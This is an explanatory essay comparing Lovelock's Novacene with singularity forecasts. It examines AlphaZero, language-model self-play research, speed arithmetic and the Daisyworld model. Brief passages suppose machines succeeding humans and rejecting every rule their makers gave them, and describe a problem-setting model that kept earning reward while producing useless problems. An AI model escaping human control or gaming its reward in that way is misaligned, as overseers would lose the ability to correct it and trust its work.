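# The Novacene and the Singularity: are predictions of machine successors to humanity credible, and how have they been received?

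## What the Novacene and the singularity are

The Novacene and the technological singularity are two predictions about what will succeed humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. In a 2019 book, the British scientist James Lovelock gave the name Novacene to a coming age in which electronic life, descended from today's artificial intelligence (AI), takes over the leading place from humans. Several people have developed the idea of the singularity. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045. Both men regard the change as a continuation of evolution and expect it to go well for humans, at least at first. They differ in that Lovelock expects machines to surpass humans, while Kurzweil expects humans to become partly machine.

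### James Lovelock and his book

Lovelock (1919–2022) spent most of his career outside universities. He worked at Britain's National Institute for Medical Research until 1961 and then for himself. His best-known invention, the electron capture detector, detects tiny traces of chemicals in the air. He used it to find chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that damage the ozone layer, first over Ireland and then on a voyage towards the Antarctic. According to Bryan Appleyard's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Lovelock also had a long sideline making gadgets for British intelligence, which he continued into his nineties.

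The idea that made Lovelock famous grew out of work for NASA, which had asked him to help look for life on Mars. He compared the two planets' atmospheres and concluded that life makes Earth's unstable and that Mars, whose atmosphere is stable, has no life. This led to the Gaia hypothesis, which he proposed in 1972 and developed over the following years with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that life and its surroundings form one system that keeps Earth habitable. The ordinary view is that life exists because conditions on Earth happen to suit it. In a 1975 *New Scientist* article, Lovelock and Sidney Epton added that life also sets and maintains those conditions. They argued this from the fact that life has lasted some 3.5 billion years, although quite small shifts in temperature, salinity or acidity could have ended it. Several eminent biologists rejected the idea, and Lovelock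 answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet whose flowers steady its temperature. Cooling is the part of Gaia that matters most for the Novacene. The sun brightens as it ages, so on Lovelock's account living things must keep the Earth from overheating.

*Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* appeared in July 2019, the month Lovelock turned 100. He had written a 55,000-word text that baffled his publisher. Over three months Appleyard, a journalist who had known him since 1988, shortened, clarified and organized it, and added some poetry. The ideas are therefore Lovelock's, but Appleyard did much to shape their order.

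The book divides recent history by who holds power over the planet. The Anthropocene is the proposed age in which humans hold this power and alter the Earth as a whole. Lovelock dates its start to 1712, when Thomas Newcomen installed his steam engine. In the Novacene, power passes to beings that will have designed and built themselves from AI systems people have already made. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from the book, Lovelock (2020) predicts that these beings will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than humans. They would see humans roughly as humans see plants, and might keep a few on show, as Kew Gardens does with plants in London.

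Lovelock tells his readers not to be afraid. He argues that the new beings will need the organic world to keep the Earth cool, so they will have a reason to protect it, and he expects no war between the two sides. He qualifies this with "initially at least", and later in the same extract he writes that the epoch will mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life. He hopes humans will have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. He gives no date for its start, saying only that it will come soon and that people are "already in the process of giving birth" to their successors. Appleyard reports Lovelock's guess that the Novacene will last about a century, a very short time for a geological epoch, because events would move so fast in a world run by such minds.

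Lovelock calls these beings cyborgs, by which he means self-sufficient beings made wholly of engineered materials. In ordinary use a cyborg is part human and part machine, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* defines the word as the product of human/machine hybridization. Lovelock knows he is departing from common usage, but he presents his own meaning as the original one, which he credits to Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the word in 1960.

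Their article does not support Lovelock's account. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, wanted to adapt astronauts' bodies to space instead of carrying an earthly environment along for them. Their cyborg is a living organism with added devices that regulate its body without its conscious attention. One example is a sensor that reads an astronaut's blood pressure, compares it with a target and releases a drug to correct the difference. The article's photograph shows a 220-gram rat with a small pump under its skin. The aim was to leave the human "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The popular meaning is therefore close to the original, and the all-machine cyborg is Lovelock's own idea.

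### How the singularity got its name

The idea of the singularity predates the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

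In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no definite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. The earliest known use of the term for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later authors usually attribute these words to von Neumann, but Ulam was summarising a conversation, and his sentence leaves open which of the two men used the term.

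In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to a runaway process, which he called an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

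Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly concerned as a writer, because a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

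Ten years later he gave the idea its standard statement at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, with the end of the human era shortly after. He listed four ways it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users
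- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge relied on the steady record of hardware progress when he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never come, in which case he expected hardware progress to begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the ever more complex design work. In his view, von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered an intelligence greater than ours essential. Without it, he thought, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb.

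Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass audience. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the two dates, 2029 and 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept them. Fisher and Severini, summarising the 2005 book, describe the singularity as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil predicts that this intelligence will then spread from Earth and fill the universe, reorganising matter and energy for computation. Lovelock similarly suggests that the final objective of intelligent life may be to turn the cosmos into information.

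### Three meanings of one word

By now the word covers a good deal. Fisher and Severini cite a survey that found at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events. It is worth keeping three meanings apart:

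- Steady exponential change. Technology improves by the same factor in every period, for instance by doubling every year.
- A limit to prediction. Beyond some point, people before it cannot work out what life after it will be like. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* that Elon University has catalogued, Vinge said this was the reason for choosing the word.
- An intelligence explosion. AI improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and machine ability runs away from the human level.

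Any of the three can be true while the other two are false. Imagine a computer that designs computers, and suppose first that human engineers double its ability every year for twenty years. This is steady exponential change without a runaway. It also brings no surprise, because anyone who knows the rule can predict that the computer will end up about a million times better, and people use it much as they expected.

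If the engineers instead add the same small amount to the computer's ability each year, its growth is linear rather than exponential. One year it slightly surpasses the best human minds and begins to produce inventions that nobody had foreseen. Every forecast of what society will look like then fails, even though there has been no intelligence explosion.

In the last version, the computer makes no progress for years, until its owners let it redesign itself. Its ability doubles in a month, then again in half a month, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It stops improving when it reaches a physical limit, far beyond the ability of any human designer. Its owners had calculated both the jump and the limit, and had confined it to designing computers, so life afterwards is much as they predicted. This version has an explosion, but no steady exponential change and no limit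 to prediction.

The arithmetic also differs. At one doubling a month, ten doublings take ten months. If the first takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten take just under two months, and in theory infinitely many would fit into two months. The second curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense because it grows without limit as it approaches a finite date. A steady exponential never does this, however steep it gets, so anyone who uses the word "singularity" for steady exponential change has to choose the date by some other standard.

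Kurzweil's forecasts rely mainly on the first meaning. Good described only the third. Vinge combined the second and third, because he thought the runaway development of superhuman minds would make the future impossible to foresee. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, and described it as one continuous exponential with no single tipping point. His claim is at least coherent on the first meaning, but on Vinge's it would require a superhuman intelligence to exist.

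### The level of the machines and the place of people

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the cognitive work people can do. Fisher and Severini describe it as AI that can "match or surpass" human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they deliberately leave this description loose because definitions are still debated. Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, so two predicted dates may not refer to the same event.

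Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Good called it ultraintelligence, and Lovelock called it hyperintelligence. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. He suggested that a thousand years of dog thoughts might contain no human insight, however fast the dog's mind ran. Lovelock's comparisons are mostly about speed, but he also expects us to understand the cyborg world about as well as a dog understands ours, which seems closer to Vinge's strong kind.

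Two more terms describe what happens to people. In a merger, which Kurzweil predicts, people extend their minds with machines, so the superintelligent beings are still, in some sense, people. In a succession, machines replace humans as the leading intelligence, whether or not humans survive. Lovelock predicts a succession that humans survive at first. Vinge thought either outcome was possible, and suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch.

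Side by side, the predictions look like this:

| | Lovelock | Good and Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the successor? | Cyborgs in his own sense: all-machine beings descended from AI | Good: ultraintelligent machines. Vinge: any superhuman intelligence, including networks and enhanced people | People who have merged with AI |
| By what mechanism? | AI systems redesign and rebuild themselves, as a further stage of evolution | Intelligent machines design better ones, in an intelligence explosion; Vinge adds enhancement of humans | Exponential growth of computing under the law of accelerating returns |
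| When? | No date; "soon" | Good: probably before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge: between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level AI by 2029, merger by 2045 |
| What becomes of humans? | They survive at first, because cyborgs need living things to keep Earth cool; biological life eventually ends | Good: they need invent nothing more, if they can control the machine. Vinge: possibly extinction, possibly a life like that of animals among humans | They extend their minds with machines and take part in what follows |

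## Lovelock's case that AI is the start of a new form of life

Lovelock's prediction of a succession rests on a biological claim, that today's AI is the ancestor of a new form of life. He makes the case in pieces, across the book and the interviews he gave about it. In order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Life on Earth advances by finding new uses for sunlight. Photosynthesis turned it into chemical energy, engines turned it into work, and computers now turn it into information.
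2. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself three board games and surpassed humans at all of them.
3. Systems like AlphaZero will come to design and copy themselves.
4. Intentional selection, in which these systems choose their own improvements, will replace natural selection.
5. Electronic beings will think about 10,000 times faster than people.
6. A new kingdom of life will therefore arise and surpass us.

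Lovelock could be wrong about sunlight and still be right about the rest. His claim that machines will design and copy themselves matters far more, because if they don't, there may be very capable machines but no new life.

### Sunlight into information

Lovelock thinks that Gaia evolves in leaps, as *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books describes. The first photosynthesising organisms used sunlight to split water and stored the energy in chemical form. *Gaia, Cyborgs, and the Novacene* (Höller, 2021) dates them to about 3.4 billion years ago. Much later, Newcomen's steam engine turned the ancient sunlight in coal into work. It pumped water out of coal mines, which gave people access to more coal. He thinks cyborgs will make the next leap by turning sunlight directly into information. He calls the bit, a unit of information with two possible values, "the fundamental particle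 from which the universe is formed".

This last leap differs from the others because a computer doesn't turn energy into information. A leaf stores some of the sun's energy in sugar, and an engine delivers some of coal's energy as motion, but a computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat. The information is the pattern in its memory. London Review of Books makes a similar objection, quoting the scholar Bruce Clarke, that Lovelock treats information as a substance on a par with energy and matter. Krzanowski (2021), in *Novacene*, adds that processing information takes a great deal of energy, so cyborgs would probably need more energy than we do.

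It is also unclear why machines should be credited with this leap. Genes held information for billions of years before computers existed. Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) reprints an extract from the book in which Lovelock says that humans evolved the ability to turn light into bits of information. Newcomen's engine is also an awkward precedent, because Lovelock says it changed the planet, but it was never alive and people built every copy. Computers could likewise transform the Earth without becoming alive.

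### What AlphaZero taught itself

Lovelock's main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had beaten a professional Go player in October 2015 after learning from both human input and self-teaching. Lovelock credits AlphaZero with autonomy and superhuman ability, and he takes the speed of its success as a sign that the Novacene has already begun.

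In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain how AlphaZero learned. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to play out promising lines, then picks a move. The program plays both sides, and each finished game is scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual score and its move probabilities closer to the choices of the search. The adjusted network plays the next games. AlphaZero starts from random play, and because it plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does.

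In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

These results show that a program can reach superhuman skill without human examples. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go. AlphaZero learned how to win, but people chose the games, programmed the rules that defined winning, designed the network and the search, and supplied 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. These limits make it hard to accept Lovelock's description of AlphaZero as "close to absolute autonomy".

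Lovelock stresses that AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and infers that it used a form of intuition rather than brute force. His figures are right, and Silver and colleagues also call its search arguably more human-like. But some of the brute-force computation took place during training instead of play. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions at a time, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, which would take a person about 90 years to look at, at one per second without a break.

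Self-play may not work as well outside games. A board game's rules never change, so a program can practise without limit, and each game ends in a score that nobody disputes. Running a hospital and writing a novel have neither fixed rules nor an undisputed score.

### Self-play beyond board games

Researchers have since tried self-play on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In 2021 Krzanowski objected that AlphaZero was nowhere near human intelligence, pointing out that AI surpassed people only in narrow domains. AlphaZero is still narrow, but the objection is weaker against language models, which already have a much broader range of abilities, including writing code, doing mathematics and helping with scientific research.

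Self-play with language models usually has one model invent problems and another solve them. In principle, both could keep improving indefinitely. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that in practice learning stalls because of the model that invents the problems. That model is rewarded for problems the solver finds hard but not impossible, and over a long run it learns to produce convoluted ones that teach the solver nothing useful.

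To fix this, the researchers added a third model, a guide, which gives lower scores to problems that are messy or irrelevant to the goal. They tested it on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison is tilted towards the small model, which had practised on those same problems throughout, while the large one had four attempts at each. The guide also depended on human input, since the researchers wrote its instructions based on flaws they found when reading the invented problems.

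*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that most of the work concerns tasks such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Even on these tasks, the gains can fade. In one setup, two maths models improved for three rounds, the larger from 45.3 to 50.6 points, but further rounds added little or made them worse.

Open-ended tasks are harder because another model usually has to judge the answers, and superficial features such as length, formatting or tone can mislead it. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 cases where these features might mislead them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time on average, and 75% when it had a written list of criteria.

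The evidence up to 2026 supports a conditional version of Lovelock's claim, that machines can teach themselves a great deal when something outside the learner can check their answers easily and reliably. No one yet knows how far such checking can extend to the rest of life.

### Machines that design and copy themselves

Lovelock thinks devices such as the processor in a mobile phone already largely design themselves, because no artisan could construct one by hand. This doesn't follow, since nobody could make a jet engine by hand either, and jet engines don't design themselves. Chip engineers rely on software to place and connect billions of transistors, but the engineers decide what the chip is for and judge whether it works.

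Computer code is closer to what Lovelock had in mind, since AI systems are software and language models can write software. But Yu and colleagues report that whole software projects, from design to testing, remain difficult for self-play because the stages depend so heavily on each other that they are hard to reward separately. AI systems that help with AI research are more relevant to the idea of an intelligence explosion than to whether machines are alive.

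According to Krzanowski, Lovelock considers a system alive if it reproduces, improves and controls itself. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but they commonly look for self-maintenance, reproduction, and heredity with variation.

Today's AI is bad at maintaining itself. A cell takes in food and rebuilds its own parts, whereas an AI model is a large file of numbers, and the data centre that runs it works only as long as people replace broken parts and supply power.

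AI only partly meets the test of reproduction. Copying a model's file is easy, but the copy does nothing without a computer, and making more computers takes mines, factories and many workers. The nearest comparison is perhaps a virus, which multiplies only by using the machinery of a living cell. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive.

AI comes closest to meeting the criterion of heredity with variation. Developers build new models from the code, data and sometimes the outputs of old ones, change some features and keep what works. People still do most of the choosing, much as dog breeders do.

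Lovelock regarded today's systems as precursors, so none of this refutes him. In 2021 he told Höller by email that cyborgs did not yet exist, unless someone like Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made them. He also accepted, in the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, that the new beings could not get started alone, because the parts they would need, such as ultrafine wires of pure metal, have no natural source. Humans must therefore act as their parents.

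The difficulty is how machines would become independent of people. They would have to run everything from mining to chip-making, and Krzanowski complains that Lovelock's book does not explain how they would evolve to that point. Machines might become more intelligent than any human without reaching it, because they could still depend on people for repairs. Nor does life require superior intelligence, as bacteria show.

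### Intentional selection

In natural selection, offspring vary at random, and the traits of those that leave more descendants spread without any plan. Lovelock expects cyborgs to correct errors as soon as they find them and to choose their own improvements.

Hay Festival's *James Lovelock talks to Rosie Boycott* (2014) describes Lovelock's earlier idea that Newcomen's engine began an "accelerated evolution", roughly a million times faster than Darwinian evolution. The exact figure is doubtful, but deliberate design can clearly be faster. An engineer can change a whole machine in one generation, or borrow a part from an unrelated machine, which no animal can do by breeding.

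But natural selection works on copying errors, so a being that corrected every one of them would stay as it was. To change, it would also need new designs and some standard for judging them. Höller asks who or what would determine the intention behind the selection. People did this for AlphaZero when they programmed the rules of chess. In the experiments of Bailey and colleagues, the standard was incomplete without the guide, and the problem-setting model kept earning its reward while its problems became less and less useful.

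Lovelock also seems undecided about whether natural selection would end. He told BBC Science Focus that the organism with the most progeny succeeds, and that he thought the same would be true of cyborgs. This is compatible with cyborgs designing their offspring deliberately, since the offspring could then compete. But in that case the designs that spread fastest would win, whatever the other cyborgs intended, which is less reassuring than wise machines choosing their own future.

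### How much faster would they think?

Lovelock gives two figures for speed. In theory, electronic life could think a million times faster than people. In practice he expects about 10,000 times, which he says is also our lead over plants. He illustrates the practical figure with a flight to Australia, which he says would seem to a cyborg to take about 3,000 years. His arithmetic is wrong. If the flight lasts 24 hours, then:

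- at 10,000 times our speed, it would feel like 240,000 hours, or about 27 years
- at a million times our speed, it would feel like 24 million hours, or about 2,700 years

His figure of 3,000 years therefore matches the million-fold gain, which he had just called improbable. With a 10,000-fold gain, the flight would have to last about 110 days to give the same figure.

Lovelock's other figures are inconsistent too. He supposes that a cyborg could detect a change in light within a femtosecond, where an early cell needed about a second, and calls this a million million times faster. The ratio is about a thousand million million, so he understates his own case by a factor of a thousand. He told BBC Science Focus that signals travel 10,000 times slower in neurons than in copper wire, but the figure he gave Höller was a million. The larger figure is more accurate, since the fastest nerve fibres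 carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and a cable at roughly 200 million, a ratio of about two million.

The more serious problem is that Lovelock infers the speed of thought from the speed of signals, and then infers intelligence from the speed of thought. A fast signal does not guarantee a fast answer, because the time also depends on how many steps the answer takes and how many can run at once. Brains have slow neurons but use enormous numbers of them in parallel.

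A fast answer is not necessarily a good one. In Lovelock's own example, Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero but did not win a single game of their match. His comparison with plants has the same weakness, because a bean plant in a film sped up 10,000 times moves about like an animal but still does not think.

Fast minds would also have to wait for slow events. Lovelock grants that cyborgs could move no faster than we do, because the same physical limits apply. If a ten-year project consisted of five years of thinking and five of experiments and construction, thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the first part to about four and a half hours. The rest would still take five years, so the whole project would be only about twice as fast.

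A faster mind might spend less time waiting for results by planning its experiments well, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. In mathematics and programming there is often little to wait for, and AlphaZero could learn in hours because its games ran entirely inside a computer. But a crop needs a season to grow, a chip factory takes years to build, and the climate takes time to respond to any attempt to cool the planet.

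### A new kingdom of life

Lovelock concludes that cyborgs will form a kingdom of their own, as plants and animals do. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Powell asked him why he expected machines and people to follow separate paths when Kurzweil expects them to converge. Lovelock said the idea came from his work with Margulis. In her account, some forms of life came to live inside others, and the results evolved separately into plants and animals. Cyborgs would relate to us as animals relate to plants. This analogy seems to support Kurzweil's view at least as much as Lovelock's, since both kingdoms began with a merger.

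The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, quoted in Powell (2019), *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, is sceptical for another reason. He says nobody knows how this will unfold, because nobody knows how brains work or what consciousness is. That is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, including Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs may look like spheres. But it is weaker evidence that machines cannot surpass us, since DeepMind built a program that plays chess better than grandmasters without knowing how their brains work.

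### The empty sky

Lovelock also draws on astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were, since the universe is old enough for them to have crossed the galaxy by now. Lovelock applies the question to machines, arguing that if beings like us had appeared earlier and built AI, it might by now dominate the universe, and astronomers would easily detect it. Because they have detected nothing, he concludes that humans are the first intelligence in the universe and that our cyborgs will be alone in it too. John Gribbin, a friend and biographer of Lovelock, thinks the book rests on the conviction that Earth is probably the only home of intelligence.

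The silence makes it hard to believe that civilisations like ours arose earlier and produced machine successors that spread in ways we would notice. Lovelock rejects the idea that others came before us, but one could equally suppose that civilisations rarely produce such machines, or that the machines do not spread.

As a toy example, suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gives even odds to civilisations being common and, independently, even odds to civilisations generally producing machines that spread visibly. That makes four equally likely cases. Seeing no such machines rules out the case in which civilisations are common and their machines spread. Civilisations are rare in two of the remaining three cases, so the probability that they are rare rises from a half to two thirds. Their machines would spread in only one of the three, so the probability of that falls from a half to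 a third. On these assumptions, the evidence that we are alone is also evidence against successors who will fill the universe.

Lovelock can answer this objection if he has separate grounds for thinking that intelligence is rare, because the silence is then unsurprising and is little evidence about machines. He told BBC Science Focus that evolution needed 3.7 billion years, in a universe 13.8 billion years old, to get from the first primitive life to an organism capable of understanding. It also needed a lot of luck, such as the collision that probably formed the Moon. This argument has some force, but it is hard to judge from one planet how long evolution takes on others.

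Lovelock's own description of the cyborgs also suggests that they might stay on Earth. Powell reports that he thought they could remain for about a billion years, although Appleyard reports a guess of about a century for the whole Novacene. Lovelock expects long journeys to bore them. Because they would think 10,000 times faster than we do, a thousand-year voyage to another star would feel like ten million years, unless they switched themselves off on the way. If such beings keep to their own planets, there could be many of them and astronomers might see nothing. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for intelligent life elsewhere, told Powell that most advanced intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic. Finding no sign of it would fit his view as well as Lovelock's.

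## Whether machines would need living things to keep Earth cool

Lovelock expects peace between humans and machines because he thinks both need living things to keep Earth cool. In his view, the brightening Sun would have made the planet uninhabitable long ago if life had not kept taking carbon dioxide out of the air. He also thinks that machines on an ocean planet, like animals, could not survive above about 50°C. In the extract that Peter Fisk reprints, Lovelock concludes that the machines will be eager to keep humans as collaborators.

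The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on making machines kind or obedient. Self-interest would be enough to make them preserve life, even if they had rejected every rule their makers gave them. But the argument works only if every step is correct, including the last, which moves from needing living things in general to needing humans in particular.

### The brightening Sun

Lovelock is right that the Sun is brightening, but he gives the wrong mechanism. As the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, fewer particles are left in the core to hold it up, so the core contracts, heats up and fuses hydrogen faster. Lovelock instead describes helium as a greenhouse gas that warms the Sun. The London Review of Books quotes his figure for the brightening as 20% over the last 3.5 billion years. Standard models of the Sun give about 30%.

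The future rate of the Sun's brightening matters more for the machines. The Sun's output rises by roughly 1% every 100 million years, a nearly steady increase rather than the exponential one Lovelock describes. People are warming the planet far faster. The carbon dioxide they have added in the roughly two centuries since the Industrial Revolution traps about as much extra heat as a 1% brighter Sun would supply.

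A brighter Sun could end life on Earth in several ways. Plants might starve first, because rain dissolves rock faster in a warmer climate, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Eventually, too little may remain for photosynthesis. Estimates of when this would kill most land plants range from several hundred million to nearly two billion years from now.

Earth could also lose its oceans in either of two ways. In a moist greenhouse, warm air carries water high into the atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space, and the planet slowly dries out. In a runaway greenhouse, Earth absorbs more sunlight than a steamy atmosphere can radiate to space, and it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. The most that such an atmosphere can radiate is somewhere near 300 watts per square metre, and Earth now absorbs about 240. Recent climate models mostly show these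 processes starting when the Sun is 10 to 20% brighter than it is today, which is at least a billion years away.

Lovelock's estimate that organic life has several hundred million years left is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little low. The first step of his argument holds. It is harder to tell whether living things are what has kept Earth cool so far.

### How Daisyworld regulates itself

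Lovelock's best-known evidence that life could do this is Daisyworld, which Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, set out in full. It is an imaginary planet with no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, where only black and white daisies grow. They differ in albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75. The model runs in a loop:

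1. The brightness of the sun and the planet's average albedo determine the planet's temperature.
2. Black daisies absorb more light, so they are warmer than the planet as a whole, and white daisies are cooler. The local temperature is the planet's temperature plus 20 × (average albedo − local albedo).
3. Local temperature determines growth. Both kinds grow fastest at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and 40°C. The growth rate is 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)².
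4. A kind of daisy spreads if its growth rate, multiplied by the share of ground still bare, exceeds a fixed death rate of 0.3. Otherwise it shrinks.
5. The new mix of daisies changes the average albedo, and with it the planet's temperature.

Suppose the planet has settled down and its sun then becomes 10% brighter. The equations give these figures:

| | Before | Just after the sun brightens | Once the daisies have adjusted |
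|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's temperature | 21.8°C | 29.0°C | 20.9°C |
| Temperature of black daisies | 27.5°C | 34.6°C | 27.5°C |
| Temperature of white daisies | 17.5°C | 24.6°C | 17.5°C |
| Growth rate of black daisies | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Growth rate of white daisies | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Ground under black daisies | 27% | 27% | 18% |
| Ground under white daisies | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Temperature with no daisies at all | 26.9°C | 34.1°C | 34.1°C |

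The extra sunlight makes the black daisies much too hot but brings the white ones closer to their ideal temperature. The black daisies die back, the white ones spread, and the planet reflects more light until both kinds grow at the same rate again.

The planet ends up cooler than it was before its sun brightened. Black and white daisies die at the same rate and compete for the same bare ground, so they can coexist only if they grow equally fast. Their temperatures must therefore be equally far from 22.5°C, where daisies grow best, with one kind above it and the other below. When the sun brightens, each kind returns to the same temperature as before, but the white daisies, which are cooler, cover more of the ground.

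Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, report that both colours of daisy survive when the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its normal level. As the sun brightens across that range, a bare planet would warm from about 6°C to 52°C, while a planet with daisies cools from about 26°C to 19°C.

Watson and Lovelock also tried to make the model fail by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady. Watson and Lovelock put this down to the hump-shaped growth curve. Whether daisies warm or cool the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a point where more daisies mean slower growth, and it stops changing.

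### What the daisies prove

The model was an answer to two biologists, W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins, who had objected that a self-regulating planet would need foresight. Dawkins asked readers to imagine plants that made oxygen for the good of all life, and then a mutant that saved itself the cost. The mutant would outgrow its neighbours, and oxygen production would die out. (Oxygen is really a waste product of photosynthesis, so a plant that stopped making it would lose its food as well. But the objection is a good one wherever helping the planet costs the organism something.)

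On Daisyworld, no daisy makes any sacrifice. Each grows or dies according to its own temperature, and this regulates the planet's temperature. The result matters because it shows that regulation is possible without purpose, which Doolittle and Dawkins had given reasons to doubt.

Daisyworld doesn't show that living things regulate Earth's temperature. Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling Earth, and called any extrapolation to it "rather tenuous". Wood and colleagues explain why many evolutionary biologists remained unconvinced. In the model, a white daisy cools both itself and the planet, so whatever helps the individual has the same effect on the whole. They regard this as a special case that is not particularly common in nature. A tree that removes carbon dioxide, for example, cools the whole world by a minute amount and benefits no more than its neighbour. Wood and colleagues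 also describe later versions of the model in which life disrupts or destroys regulation, though they add that the realism of these versions is open to question.

The result also depends on the model's details. In *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, Weber and Robinson report that the formula for how heat moves between patches of daisies is essential to the steady temperature, and that daisies that can adapt to new temperatures no longer keep it steady. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that adaptation can widen the range of conditions in which life persists. These findings are compatible because daisies that tolerate heat last longer on a hot planet but do less to stop it from getting hot. Lovelock's argument requires life to regulate the temperature, not just survive it.

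### Does life keep the real Earth cool?

On Earth, the main candidate for a regulator is carbon dioxide rather than albedo. Lovelock and Watson (1982) proposed that life controls the long-term temperature through this gas, and in the 1983 article they sketched how this might work. If the planet cools, barren polar regions spread and life becomes less active. Life then removes less carbon dioxide, so the gas builds up and the planet warms again.

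The ice ages fit this sketch poorly. Carbon dioxide fell as the planet cooled, which made the cold worse. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock admires the low of 180 parts per million about 18,000 years ago as a remarkable achievement of Gaia. That low level did help keep Earth cool, but ice covered much of the northern continents at the time, and a regulator should have been countering the cold.

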